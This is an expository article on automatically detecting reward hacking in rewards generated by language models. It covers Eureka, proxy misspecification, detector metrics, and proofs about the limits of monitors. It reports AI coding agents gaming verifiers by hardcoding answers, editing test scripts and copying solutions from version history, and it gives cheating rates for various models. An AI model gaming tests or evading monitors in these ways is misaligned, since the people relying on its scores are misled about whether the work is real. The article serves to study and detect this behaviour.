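# Automated detection of reward hacking as a test of generated reward functions

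## Generated rewards and the basic terms of detection

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system scores well on the measure used to train it but does badly at the task behind that measure. It happens mainly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The rule that computes this reward is called the reward function. Engineers have traditionally written reward functions by hand, but since about 2023 language models have written them too, sometimes hundreds for a single task, and nobody reads them all. One way to test a generated reward function is to train a system on it and have a second program, called a detector, look for signs of hacking.

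### Policies, returns and rewards

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025) defines it by five parts: a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R that assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every step the agent observes the state and acts, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent picks actions using its policy π, which gives a probability distribution over actions for each state and is now usually a neural network.

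A whole run yields a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the discounted sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …, and training adjusts the network to increase the expected return. The task enters this procedure only through R, so training proceeds in the same way even if R is wrong.

Designers can seldom write down what they want as a formula, so they train on something they can compute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for the true reward, which captures what the developers want and which nobody observes during training, and r̃ for the proxy reward that replaces it. The paper calls the proxy misspecified if it does not rank outcomes in the same order as r*. A proxy that doubled every true score would do no harm, because the order would stay the same.

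The same scheme covers language models, with the prompt as the state and the model's output as the action. Their reward often comes from a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code behaves as expected. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, points out that passing tests are a proxy for working code, just as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

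### Cars merging onto a highway

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give a simple example to keep in mind throughout. In a traffic simulator, cars on a ramp try to merge onto a busy highway. A standard model of human driving controls the cars already on the highway, which go as fast as they can and brake when they come close to the car ahead. The policy observes the position and speed of the merging car and of the cars in front of and behind it, and sets the merging car's acceleration.

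The designer wants short commutes, so the true reward depends on average commute time. The proxy is average speed. Both seem to favour flowing traffic, and small policy networks trained on the proxy merged the car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. The highway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars and no longer had to brake for merging traffic, so average speed went up. Average commute time got much worse because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

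Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging slows all ten cars in a scene to 25 metres per second, so their average speed is 25. If one car instead stands still and the other nine drive at 30, the average is 27. The proxy scores the second outcome higher. Because the fault is in the reward, a sufficiently good optimiser will find that outcome even when nothing goes wrong in training.

Across four simulated settings (traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified proxies, of three kinds:

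- **Wrong weights:** the proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportion, for instance too small a penalty on acceleration and therefore on carbon emissions.
- **Wrong quantity:** the proxy replaces one quantity with another that seems to express the same idea, as speed replaces commute time on the highway.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy covers too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

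Five of the nine led to policies with low true reward. The other four did not, although they too were wrong by construction.

### How a language model writes a reward

Pan and colleagues knew where their errors were because they had planted them, but nobody knows beforehand whether a generated reward contains an error. The best-known method for generating rewards is Eureka, which works as a loop. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) applied it to 29 simulated robot tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to passing objects between two mechanical hands.

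1. GPT-4, the language model in most of the experiments, receives the simulator's source code without any reward code, a short description of the task and some general advice on format. It writes K reward programs independently of one another, with K = 16. Some of them do not run, but in every environment a batch of 16 contained at least one that did.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each working program.
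3. A fitness function F, which people have supplied, scores the trained policies.
4. The program behind the best-scoring policy goes back into the prompt together with a "reward reflection", a text that lists how F and each component of the reward changed in the course of training. The accompanying instructions suggest, for example, that GPT-4 rescale, rewrite or discard a component whose value hardly moved.
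5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised programs and the cycle repeats, for five iterations in all. The search starts afresh five times, and the output is the program with the highest F.

That makes up to 400 reward programs for each task. The goal is to find the program R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy trained on R. Eureka therefore grades a reward program by the behaviour it produces, never by reading the program. Automated detection of reward hacking uses the same idea.

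Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Both figures are based on F, which came from the people who had built the benchmarks, not from the language model. For the pole, F is the time until it falls. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet, F is 1 if the door has moved past a set point and 0 otherwise, and for a running humanoid it is the distance gained. These measures are crude, but they concern the outcome.

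Without F, the loop cannot carry out step 3, choose a best program in step 4 or make the final selection in step 5. The values of the reward's components remain, but they show only how well the policy maximises the program, whatever the program rewards. In the highway example, they would show average speed rising. Comparing the program with one written by a human expert would not help much either. Ma and colleagues found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and that a few correlated negatively yet did much better as measured by F. Without F, such a program could equally well be a discovery or a mistake. If a language model supplies a score in place of F, that score is open to the same doubt.

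F is also a proxy, though a better one. Ma and colleagues concede that it may not fully match human intent and that no such function exists for many open-ended tasks. In one experiment, they had a person describe what was wrong with the humanoid's running and gave these comments to GPT-4 in place of the automatic reflection. They then showed 20 people videos of two runners, one trained with a reward from this procedure and the other with the best reward from the ordinary loop. A large majority preferred the first, which ran somewhat slower but had a steadier gait, whereas F scores the second higher because it counts only distance.

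### Detectors and how to score them

A detector tries to recover part of what F would have told. Detectors fall into three main families, and the highway shows how each would work. An anomaly detector looks for behaviour that is odd in itself, such as a car that stands on a ramp for a whole run. A distance-based detector compares the policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, for instance a small network that people have already seen merge acceptably. A held-out check measures success by a test that played no part in training or selection, such as commute time where the reward was speed. (Eureka's F is not a held-out check in this sense, since the loop selects by it.)

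The measures of a detector's quality all come from counting its correct and incorrect classifications. Suppose that 1,000 policies were trained on generated rewards, that 100 of them hack, and that we know which ones. The counts below are invented.

| | Detector flags the policy | Detector passes the policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy hacks | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Policy is honest | 90 false alarms | 810 correct passes | 900 |
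| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real hacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the remaining 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest policies that the detector flags, 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of the flagged policies are honest. Some papers also report an F-1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.59 here and is unrelated to the fitness function F.

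Precision changes when hacks become rarer because it uses both rows of the table, while recall and the false alarm rate each use only one row and stay the same.

Most detectors give each policy a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold set by the user. A lower threshold catches more hacks but also raises more false alarms. The table describes only one threshold, while AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all of them. It is the probability that a random hack scores higher than a random honest policy. Say two hacks score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest policies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hack with an honest policy, and the hack scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. Like recall, AUROC does not depend on how common hacks are, so a detector with a high AUROC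 can still raise mostly false alarms when hacks are rare.

These calculations require knowing which policies actually hack. Pan and colleagues had written the true reward themselves, and one of them used it to label each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. They excluded the ambiguous policies, which presumably made detection easier than it would be in practice.

### How common reward hacking is

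A detector's precision depends on how often hacks occur, and figures from 2026 range from roughly zero to 80%. These figures are for language-model agents on test tasks, and none measures how often policies hack a generated reward.

The most detailed audit is *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that builds benchmarks. It covers 3,810 runs that had passed the automatic check of one of five benchmarks. Language models judged each run, and a run counted as a confirmed hack only if the record showed a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to take it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, confirmed hacks by Anthropic's models rose from 24% of passed tasks with Opus 4.7 to 73% with Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. The rate for OpenAI's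 models rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 0% with GPT-6 Astra. The most common hack by far was looking up the finished solution in the project's version history.

Luo and colleagues do not treat the last step as evidence that reward hacking has been fixed, because they used existing runs in which some models may have had access to the version history or the internet while others did not. The newest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, and tasks a model fails are not counted. This second effect is small for Fable, since Fable 5 still had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed. The judges have been checked only lightly. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31.

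Newer figures come from a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, over 25 test scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* adds that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places.

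Other tests found much higher rates of cheating in the same families of models. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, hid a file with the finished answer in each task of its CheatBench. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a second-hand account, reports that OpenAI's Astra was the most honest model tested but still cheated 48.2% of the time, while Grok 4.6 cheated in 81.5% of trials. Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks and in all of the tasks that asked for reports or factual knowledge. Nobody had told the models to leave the file alone, so some of this is arguably not cheating. Rogero cites a result from the evaluation group METR, in which Opus 4.6 attempted a hack in about 80% of its tries at an early version of a programming test called MirrorCode. He finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often.

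The hacking rate therefore depends on both the model and the test, so no single number can serve as the background frequency for a new reward. The frequency chosen greatly affects the share of a detector's flags that are correct. The detector in the table has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. If hacks were as rare as in Gray Swan's result for GPT-6.2 Astra, about 6% of its flags would be correct, compared with 93% at the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

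## What a detected hack shows about the reward, and what silence shows

Someone who trains a policy on a generated reward and runs a detector over it will tend to treat a flag as evidence that the reward is flawed, and the absence of a flag as evidence that it is sound. Both inferences rest on the behaviour of one policy, but they need different premises. They also depend on what "flawed" means, and the literature has two definitions that do not always agree.

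### Two definitions of a hackable reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare rewards by the way they rank policies. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J̃(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

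J̃(π) < J̃(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. It is enough that such a pair exists, even if training never makes that move.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point per clean room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. Any set of clean rooms that scores higher on this proxy includes at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and leaving the kitchen dirty loses at most one point, so the true reward cannot fall. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on it than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but earns one point of true reward instead of two.

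The proxy that omits the kitchen is safe only if the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on nine days out of ten, and another cleans only the kitchen, every day. The attic robot averages 0.9 on both rewards, while the kitchen robot averages 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank the robots in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if policies may randomise freely, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

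The reason is geometric. Expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis per state-action pair, and each reward is a direction in that space. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step increases expected return under one and decreases it under the other. If the policies fill a region without gaps, there is a policy at the end of that step. The same problem arises among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain such regions. For a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxy does exist, provided that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this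 condition to the original theorem. However, the existence of such a proxy is little evidence that a particular reward written by a language model is unhackable.

By this standard, nearly every generated reward is flawed before anyone trains on it, whatever a detector later finds. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". It counts pairs of policies that training would hardly ever reach. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not find a policy that solves climate change, even though that policy would score badly on dishwashing and very well on what people want.

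Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tie the definition to a base policy, meaning some existing way of doing the task. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. This excludes, for instance, the true reward with its sign reversed, which nobody would choose as a stand-in. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy:

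J(π) < J(π_base).

The proxy is hackable if some optimal policy for it does so. (In the same set-up, the distance between the two policies bounds the loss of true reward.) *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition in one of its proofs and describes it as less strict than the ranking definition.

The highway policy that stops a car on the ramp is a hack by this test. In the version by Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward is the negative of total commute time. The base policy, which imitates human drivers, earned about −2,280, while policies trained on average speed earned about −57,380. Whether average speed qualifies as a proxy depends on which policies one samples. It correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in this setting when they sampled from policies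 in training.

The cleaning robot shows how the definitions can disagree. Under the ranking definition, the proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable. Suppose the base policy is a careless predecessor that cleans each room independently on three days out of ten, or 0.9 rooms a day on average. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then about 0.58, which is enough for it to count as a proxy under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. Any policy that maximises the proxy cleans the attic every day, so it averages at least one room a day, more than the predecessor's 0.9. The proxy is therefore not hackable under their definition. If the predecessor had cleaned each room on half of all days, it would have averaged 1.5 rooms, and the same proxy would be hackable because a robot that cleaned only the attic would do worse.

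The base-policy definition is more useful for testing generated rewards because the result of applying it isn't known in advance. But it requires a base policy, which a new task may not have.

### From a hack to a flawed reward

A genuine hack proves that the proxy reward is hackable under the ranking definition, which requires only one pair of policies where the first earns more than the second on the proxy but less on the true reward. The trained policy and some reference policy form that pair, and good behaviour elsewhere does not change this result. A flagged policy may not belong to such a pair, though, because a detector works from symptoms and has no access to the true reward.

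In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) come close to directly testing how well one symptom, hardcoding, indicates a faulty reward. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and left most of each problem's tests in a file that the agent could read and edit. An agent hardcodes when it writes the expected answers into its program, or has the program read them from the test file, instead of computing them. The tests were sound for 145 problems. For the other nine, they accepted only one of several correct outputs or contradicted the problem statement. A human reviewer checked every run that an automatic detector had flagged.

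| Agent and model | Hardcoded answers, 9 problems with faulty tests | Hardcoded answers, 145 problems with sound tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 4 (44.4%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 3 (33.3%) | 3 (2.1%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2 (22.2%) | 0 (0%) |

Only 6% of the problems had faulty tests, but nine of the 13 runs with hardcoded answers (69%) were on those problems. Hardcoding was strong evidence that a problem's tests were faulty, but the other four runs were on problems without faulty tests.

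With only nine faulty problems, a single run moves an agent's hardcoding rate by 11 percentage points. The sample may also be biased, because the researchers found two of the nine only when they reviewed the runs, and a hack may have drawn their attention to them. Even in the worst case, where all three agents hardcoded both of those problems and both belonged in the sound group, hardcoding would still have occurred in 14% of runs on faulty problems and 2% of runs on sound ones. The experiment also does not show what training on a faulty verifier would produce, because the agents were finished models from 2025 that had not been trained on this one and were meeting the tests for the first time.

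Whether a faulty verifier leads to hardcoding probably depends on the kind of fault. In at least one of the nine problems, the expected output followed no rule, so an honest program had almost no chance of passing. Hardcoding in such a case is a sign that the verifier rejects correct answers. An agent has less reason to hardcode when the verifier accepts wrong answers, because an honest but incomplete program may pass anyway.

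Some of the hacks on sound problems also gained nothing. At least two of Claude Code's three hardcoded programs failed even the visible tests, because the agent had hardcoded only a few of the answers. Gemini CLI once edited the testing script to remove its time limit. Gabor and colleagues class this as reward hacking, but the submitted program was correct and also passed the original script. A detector for edited files would correctly flag that run, even though it did not combine high proxy reward with low true reward. The run shows that the agent could tamper with the tests, but not whether the tests rank programs wrongly.

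Honest failure is a more common source of confusion. On the sound problems, between 21% and 37% of the agents' programs were legitimate attempts that did not work. Most of these also failed the visible tests, so they scored badly on both rewards and are no evidence against the tests. The difficult cases are programs that pass the visible tests but fail tests the agent never saw. Of the 14 such programs across all problems, seven were hacks, three were crude shortcuts, three were merely too slow, and one overlooked an edge case. Calling the last four hacks would be a false alarm about the policy, but they still count against the reward because they got full marks on the visible tests without solving the problem.

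A policy can also score well because of a fault in the simulator. In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river and earns points by passing checkpoints and destroying enemies. Pan and colleagues used the game score as the true reward, and their proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the simulator keeps running, which earned them a high proxy reward. The obvious repair is to fix the simulator, but the proxy is also partly at fault, since a stationary plane would presumably have earned nothing under the game score.

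*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this kind of failure model exploitation. Its definition holds the reward fixed and varies the transition function. A simulator is exploitable if two policies rank one way in the simulator and the other way in reality. The paper proves that any such case can be redescribed as reward hacking. If π does better in the simulator and π′ does better in reality, we can define a second reward that equals, for each state and action, how often π′ visits it in the simulator minus how often π does. Under this reward, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences, which is positive. The original reward then looks like a misspecified proxy for the second one, even though nobody wanted the second one.

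If a reward function gives a higher score for pressing one button when the designer wanted the other, no change to the simulator will make the other score higher. Bad behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether the fault is in the reward or the simulator. Running the same policy with the same reward in a corrected or independent simulator helps to tell them apart. If the policy's return collapses there, the policy depended on the bug.

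This check matters for rewards such as Eureka's, where all training takes place in simulation, because ruling out simulator faults requires a very accurate simulator. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return exceeds 100. Under the paper's bound, guaranteeing that no reversal exceeds one point in both simulator and reality then requires every transition probability to be correct to within about 0.0001. That is a worst case, and the actual reversals may be much smaller.

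### From silence to a sound reward

A detector may report no hacking because the reward is sound and the policy has nothing to exploit. It may also report none because the policy has not yet learned to exploit a flawed reward, or because the detector missed the exploit. Even a perfect detector would not reveal flaws that the policy never exploited during training.

Experiments by Pan and colleagues show how often that can happen. For each of nine misspecified proxies, they trained policies with neural networks of different widths and depths and measured both the proxy reward and the true reward. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

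| Setting | What is wrong with the proxy | True reward as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No fall |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
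| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No fall |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No fall |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Gradual fall |

The four proxies without a fall would have passed a test at these network sizes. The sudden falls are more worrying because the policies behaved acceptably up to some size and then began to behave in a qualitatively different way, as when the merging car stopped merging. A designer who tested the average-speed proxy only on small networks would have seen no hack and no trend towards one.

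Some of the proxies that caused no fall in true reward across network sizes can still cause one. When Pan and colleagues kept the network fixed and trained longer on the Riverraid proxy that undervalues smooth movement, true reward rose at first and then declined. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered true reward in the traffic setting, and more frequent testing of the population lowered it slightly in the epidemic setting. "No fall" therefore applies only to the network sizes they tried, and improving the policy in another way may expose the flaw. Skalse and colleagues warn more generally that simple behaviour that is good by the true reward may appear early in training and lead people to trust the proxy, before further optimisation moves the policy away from that behaviour.

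A capable model may also leave a known flaw unexploited. ImpossibleBench is a benchmark whose tests are deliberately wrong, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Gabor and colleagues cite its cheating rates on contest problems as roughly 0% for GPT-5 and 5% for Sonnet 4. In their own study, the same models hardcoded answers to 44% and 33% of the faulty problems. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hardcode a correct alternative answer than a wrong one. Whatever the reason, GPT-5 almost never cheated on ImpossibleBench's contest problems, even though the verifier was wrong every time.

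Before trusting a detector's silence, it helps to know whether the policy is good enough for its behaviour to reveal anything about the reward. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of when a comparison between several generated rewards becomes reliable. Its procedure, called fork verification, interrupts training at a checkpoint and makes one copy of the learner for each candidate reward, including the policy, value estimates and optimiser state. Each copy trains briefly on its own candidate, and then all the copies are scored with the same measure of success. Because the copies share a starting point, luck in the earlier training cannot favour one candidate over another.

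Their main task is a simulated robot arm that has to open a cabinet, with three candidate rewards. They tried four checkpoints and four fork lengths, from 50 to 400 updates, and repeated the forks. They counted a ranking as informative if the most frequent winner came first in at least 75% of the repeats and the lower 95% confidence bound on its lead exceeded 0.01 on the success measure. At the earliest checkpoint, step 500, no fork length gave an informative ranking. Forks of 200 or 400 updates first gave one at step 1,000, and forks of 50 or 100 updates first gave one at step 1,500.

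Wu and colleagues conclude that rankings become reliable once the policy is competent enough. Their grid is better evidence that rewards cannot be told apart with a weak policy than that a competent one ranks them reliably. Only five of the 16 combinations passed the criterion, and none did at the last checkpoint, step 2,000. At step 1,500, forks of 50, 100 and 400 updates all gave rankings that counted as informative, but the 400-update forks had a different winner from the other two. Every agreement rate in the grid is 50%, 75% or 100%, so each probably rests on about four repeats.

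The rest of the study also used few seeds, which are separate training runs with their own random numbers. The main comparison used eight. A schedule that began with an easy reward and soon switched to a stricter one reached a mean peak success of 0.389, against 0.215 for the stricter reward from the start, but the runs varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.305). The tests of schedules on fresh seeds used five, and some reference results with generated rewards used two or three.

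In two of their other tasks, the comparison could not separate good training schedules from bad ones. All three schedules failed at cube stacking, with mean peak success below 0.003, and every schedule reached the maximum score of 499 at ball balancing. Like Eureka's loop, fork verification needs a measure of success that does not come from the rewards themselves, so it can show that a policy is too weak to judge by but cannot replace the true reward.

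### How the probabilities combine

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a language model writes 1,000 rewards and 600 of them are flawed, meaning that an optimal policy would do worse than a base policy. The detector misses 20% of hacks and raises a false alarm on 10% of honest policies. If training always finds the flaw in a flawed reward, the detector flags 480 of the 600 flawed rewards and 40 of the 400 sound ones. Of the 520 flagged rewards, 92% are flawed, compared with 25% of the 480 unflagged ones. A flag is therefore close to conclusive, and silence is decent evidence that a reward is sound, since it lowers the chance of a flaw from 60% to 25%.

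Now suppose the policy finds the flaw only half the time. In the other half there is no hack to detect, so any flag the detector raises is a false positive.

| | Detector flags the policy | Detector is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward flawed, policy exploits it | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Reward flawed, policy has not found the flaw | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| Reward sound | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

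Of the 310 flagged rewards, 270 (87%) are flawed, so a flag is still nearly as strong a sign of a flaw as before. Of the 690 unflagged rewards, 330 (48%) are flawed, so the absence of a flag lowers the estimated chance of a flaw only from 60% to 48%.

In general, let p be the share of flawed rewards, e the chance that training exposes a flaw, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate. A flawed reward draws a flag with probability s = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f, and the share of flawed rewards among the unflagged is

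p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A better detector changes m and f but not e. With a detector that never misses and never raises a false alarm, 300 of the 700 unflagged rewards (43%) would still be flawed. That share is only five percentage points lower than with the original detector. If training found every flaw and the detector stayed the same, the share would fall by 23 points.

A value of one half for e is plausible. Pan and colleagues labelled 74 policies of various sizes, across five combinations of setting and proxy, and 38 of them (51%) were problematic. The rate for a new reward and a particular network could be much higher or lower. Repeating the run won't necessarily raise it. If independent runs each had a one-half chance of exposing a flaw, at least one of two runs would expose it three times in four, but a small network won't exploit a flaw that only large networks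 exploit, however many runs there are.

Silence from the detector is better evidence about the policy than about the reward. In the table, only 60 of the 690 unflagged policies (9%) are hacking. That 9% is the relevant figure for someone who plans to use the same policy under the test's conditions. But a larger network trained on the same reward may find flaws that the tested policy did not, so anyone who plans to train one has to consider the 48%.

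## Why the training record alone cannot show that a reward is flawed

The arithmetic above took the detector's miss rate and false alarm rate as given, but how low they can be depends on what information the detector has. Training already produces a lot of data, and a detector that needed only that data could be run on any generated reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no such detector can work in general. A sound reward could have produced exactly the same data as a flawed one, so the detector raises an alarm equally often in both cases.

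### What the monitor sees

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common way to train language models on mathematics and code. For a prompt x and a response y, the verifier returns R(x, y) = 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. A second label, c(x, y), is 1 if the response does the task and 0 otherwise. Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, and they call every accepted but incorrect response a hack. This broad definition includes programs written in good faith that have bugs the tests miss.

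Their result has three premises:

1. The monitor sees the full training record, which contains the prompts, the responses, the verifier's verdicts and anything computed from them, including the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients.
2. Training never consults c. It uses only the verdicts.
3. Any labelling that agrees with the verifier's rejections is possible. Rejected responses are wrong, and any selection of the accepted ones may be wrong too.

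### The proof with two accepted responses

Suppose a prompt asks for a program and the policy can write only three, A, B and C. The verifier accepts A and B and rejects C. The reward is sound if A and B are both correct, but flawed if A is correct and B is a hack.

If we train twice, once under each labelling, with the same initial policy and the same random numbers, both runs draw the same first response, say B. The verifier accepts it in both runs, because its output doesn't depend on the labelling, so both runs make the same update. The two policies are still identical, so they draw the same second response, and so on to the end of training. The two training records are therefore identical, and any calculation gives the same result on both.

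A monitor that has only the record must therefore give the same answer under both labellings. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false under the first labelling, and if it doesn't, it misses the hack under the second. Randomness in the training or in the monitor doesn't help, because the argument holds for each set of random numbers and therefore on average. A monitor that catches the hack in 80% of runs also raises a false alarm in 80% of runs when there is no hack, and its AUROC for telling the two labellings apart is 50%.

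In the notation of the previous section, 1 − m equals f, so the share of flawed rewards among the unflagged equals p, the share before the test. If 600 of 1,000 rewards are flawed, 60% of the unflagged ones are flawed, even if training exposes every flaw.

Even if we know that one response is a hack, the record doesn't show which one. Under a third labelling, B is correct and A is the hack, and the record is the same. If the monitor must classify B as correct or incorrect, its error probabilities under the second and third labellings add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. For the same reason, no method that adjusts training from the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. An update that makes B rarer removes hacks under the second labelling and correct responses under the third.

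### When the share of hacks grows

Moya and colleagues also work out when training makes hacks more common among accepted responses. They model training as a continuous movement of the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the acceptance probability fastest. Let G be the correct responses, H the hacks and N the rejected responses, and let q be the share of hacks among accepted responses. For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which points in the direction that makes the group more likely. The hacked share grows exactly when

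(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share, so a larger share strengthens the push towards hacks if the gradients stay the same.

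In the three-program example, suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each program and converts the scores to probabilities with the usual softmax formula. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share q grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. Say the policy writes A 20% of the time, B 40% and C 40%. If B is the hack, q is two thirds and grows. If A is the hack, q is one third and the same training reduces it. Evaluating the condition requires knowing which responses are hacks, so the condition explains how hacking spreads but can't be used to detect it.

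Correctness does not necessarily fall when hacks make up a growing share of accepted responses, because the overall acceptance rate is also rising. In a small simulated problem with an initial acceptance rate of two thirds, correctness rose throughout when hacks started at 10% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when they started at 50%.

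Training on a flawed reward does not always increase reward hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small code models for 400 steps on 250 programming tasks whose original test suites, with about three tests per task, accept some wrong programs. Zhang then checked the accepted programs against a larger suite of about 105 tests per task. The rate of accepted programs that failed the larger suite stayed flat in two model families and declined in a third. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, which suggests that they were repeating old mistakes rather than learning to exploit the tests. Zhang makes no claim about longer training or models above 1.5 billion parameters.

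### A verifier that checks two digits

Moya and colleagues tested their analysis on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gives a string of six digits to convert and a table for replacing each 1 and 2 with a pair of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121221 becomes 122112212112. The verifier checks only the last two digits, so it accepts 1,024 answers, only one of which is correct. The prompt also contains a hint that has the right last two digits but an error somewhere before them, so copying it is a hack.

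The researchers first fine-tuned the model on examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. They then trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. In some runs, they also randomly audited accepted responses by looking up the true label c. The results below are for test prompts, and those for the trained policies are averages over five runs.

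| | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary training | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Average reward can't tell the second row from the fourth, although one policy is almost always wrong and the other almost always right.

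For each audited hack, the method estimates the direction in parameter space that would make such responses more likely, then updates the policy in the opposite direction. When it audits only a quarter of accepted responses, it gives each audited hack four times the weight so that the estimated direction is right on average. It also removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. This step, called projection, raised correctness sooner but not to a higher final level. Without projection, auditing a quarter of accepted responses led to 96.1% correctness.

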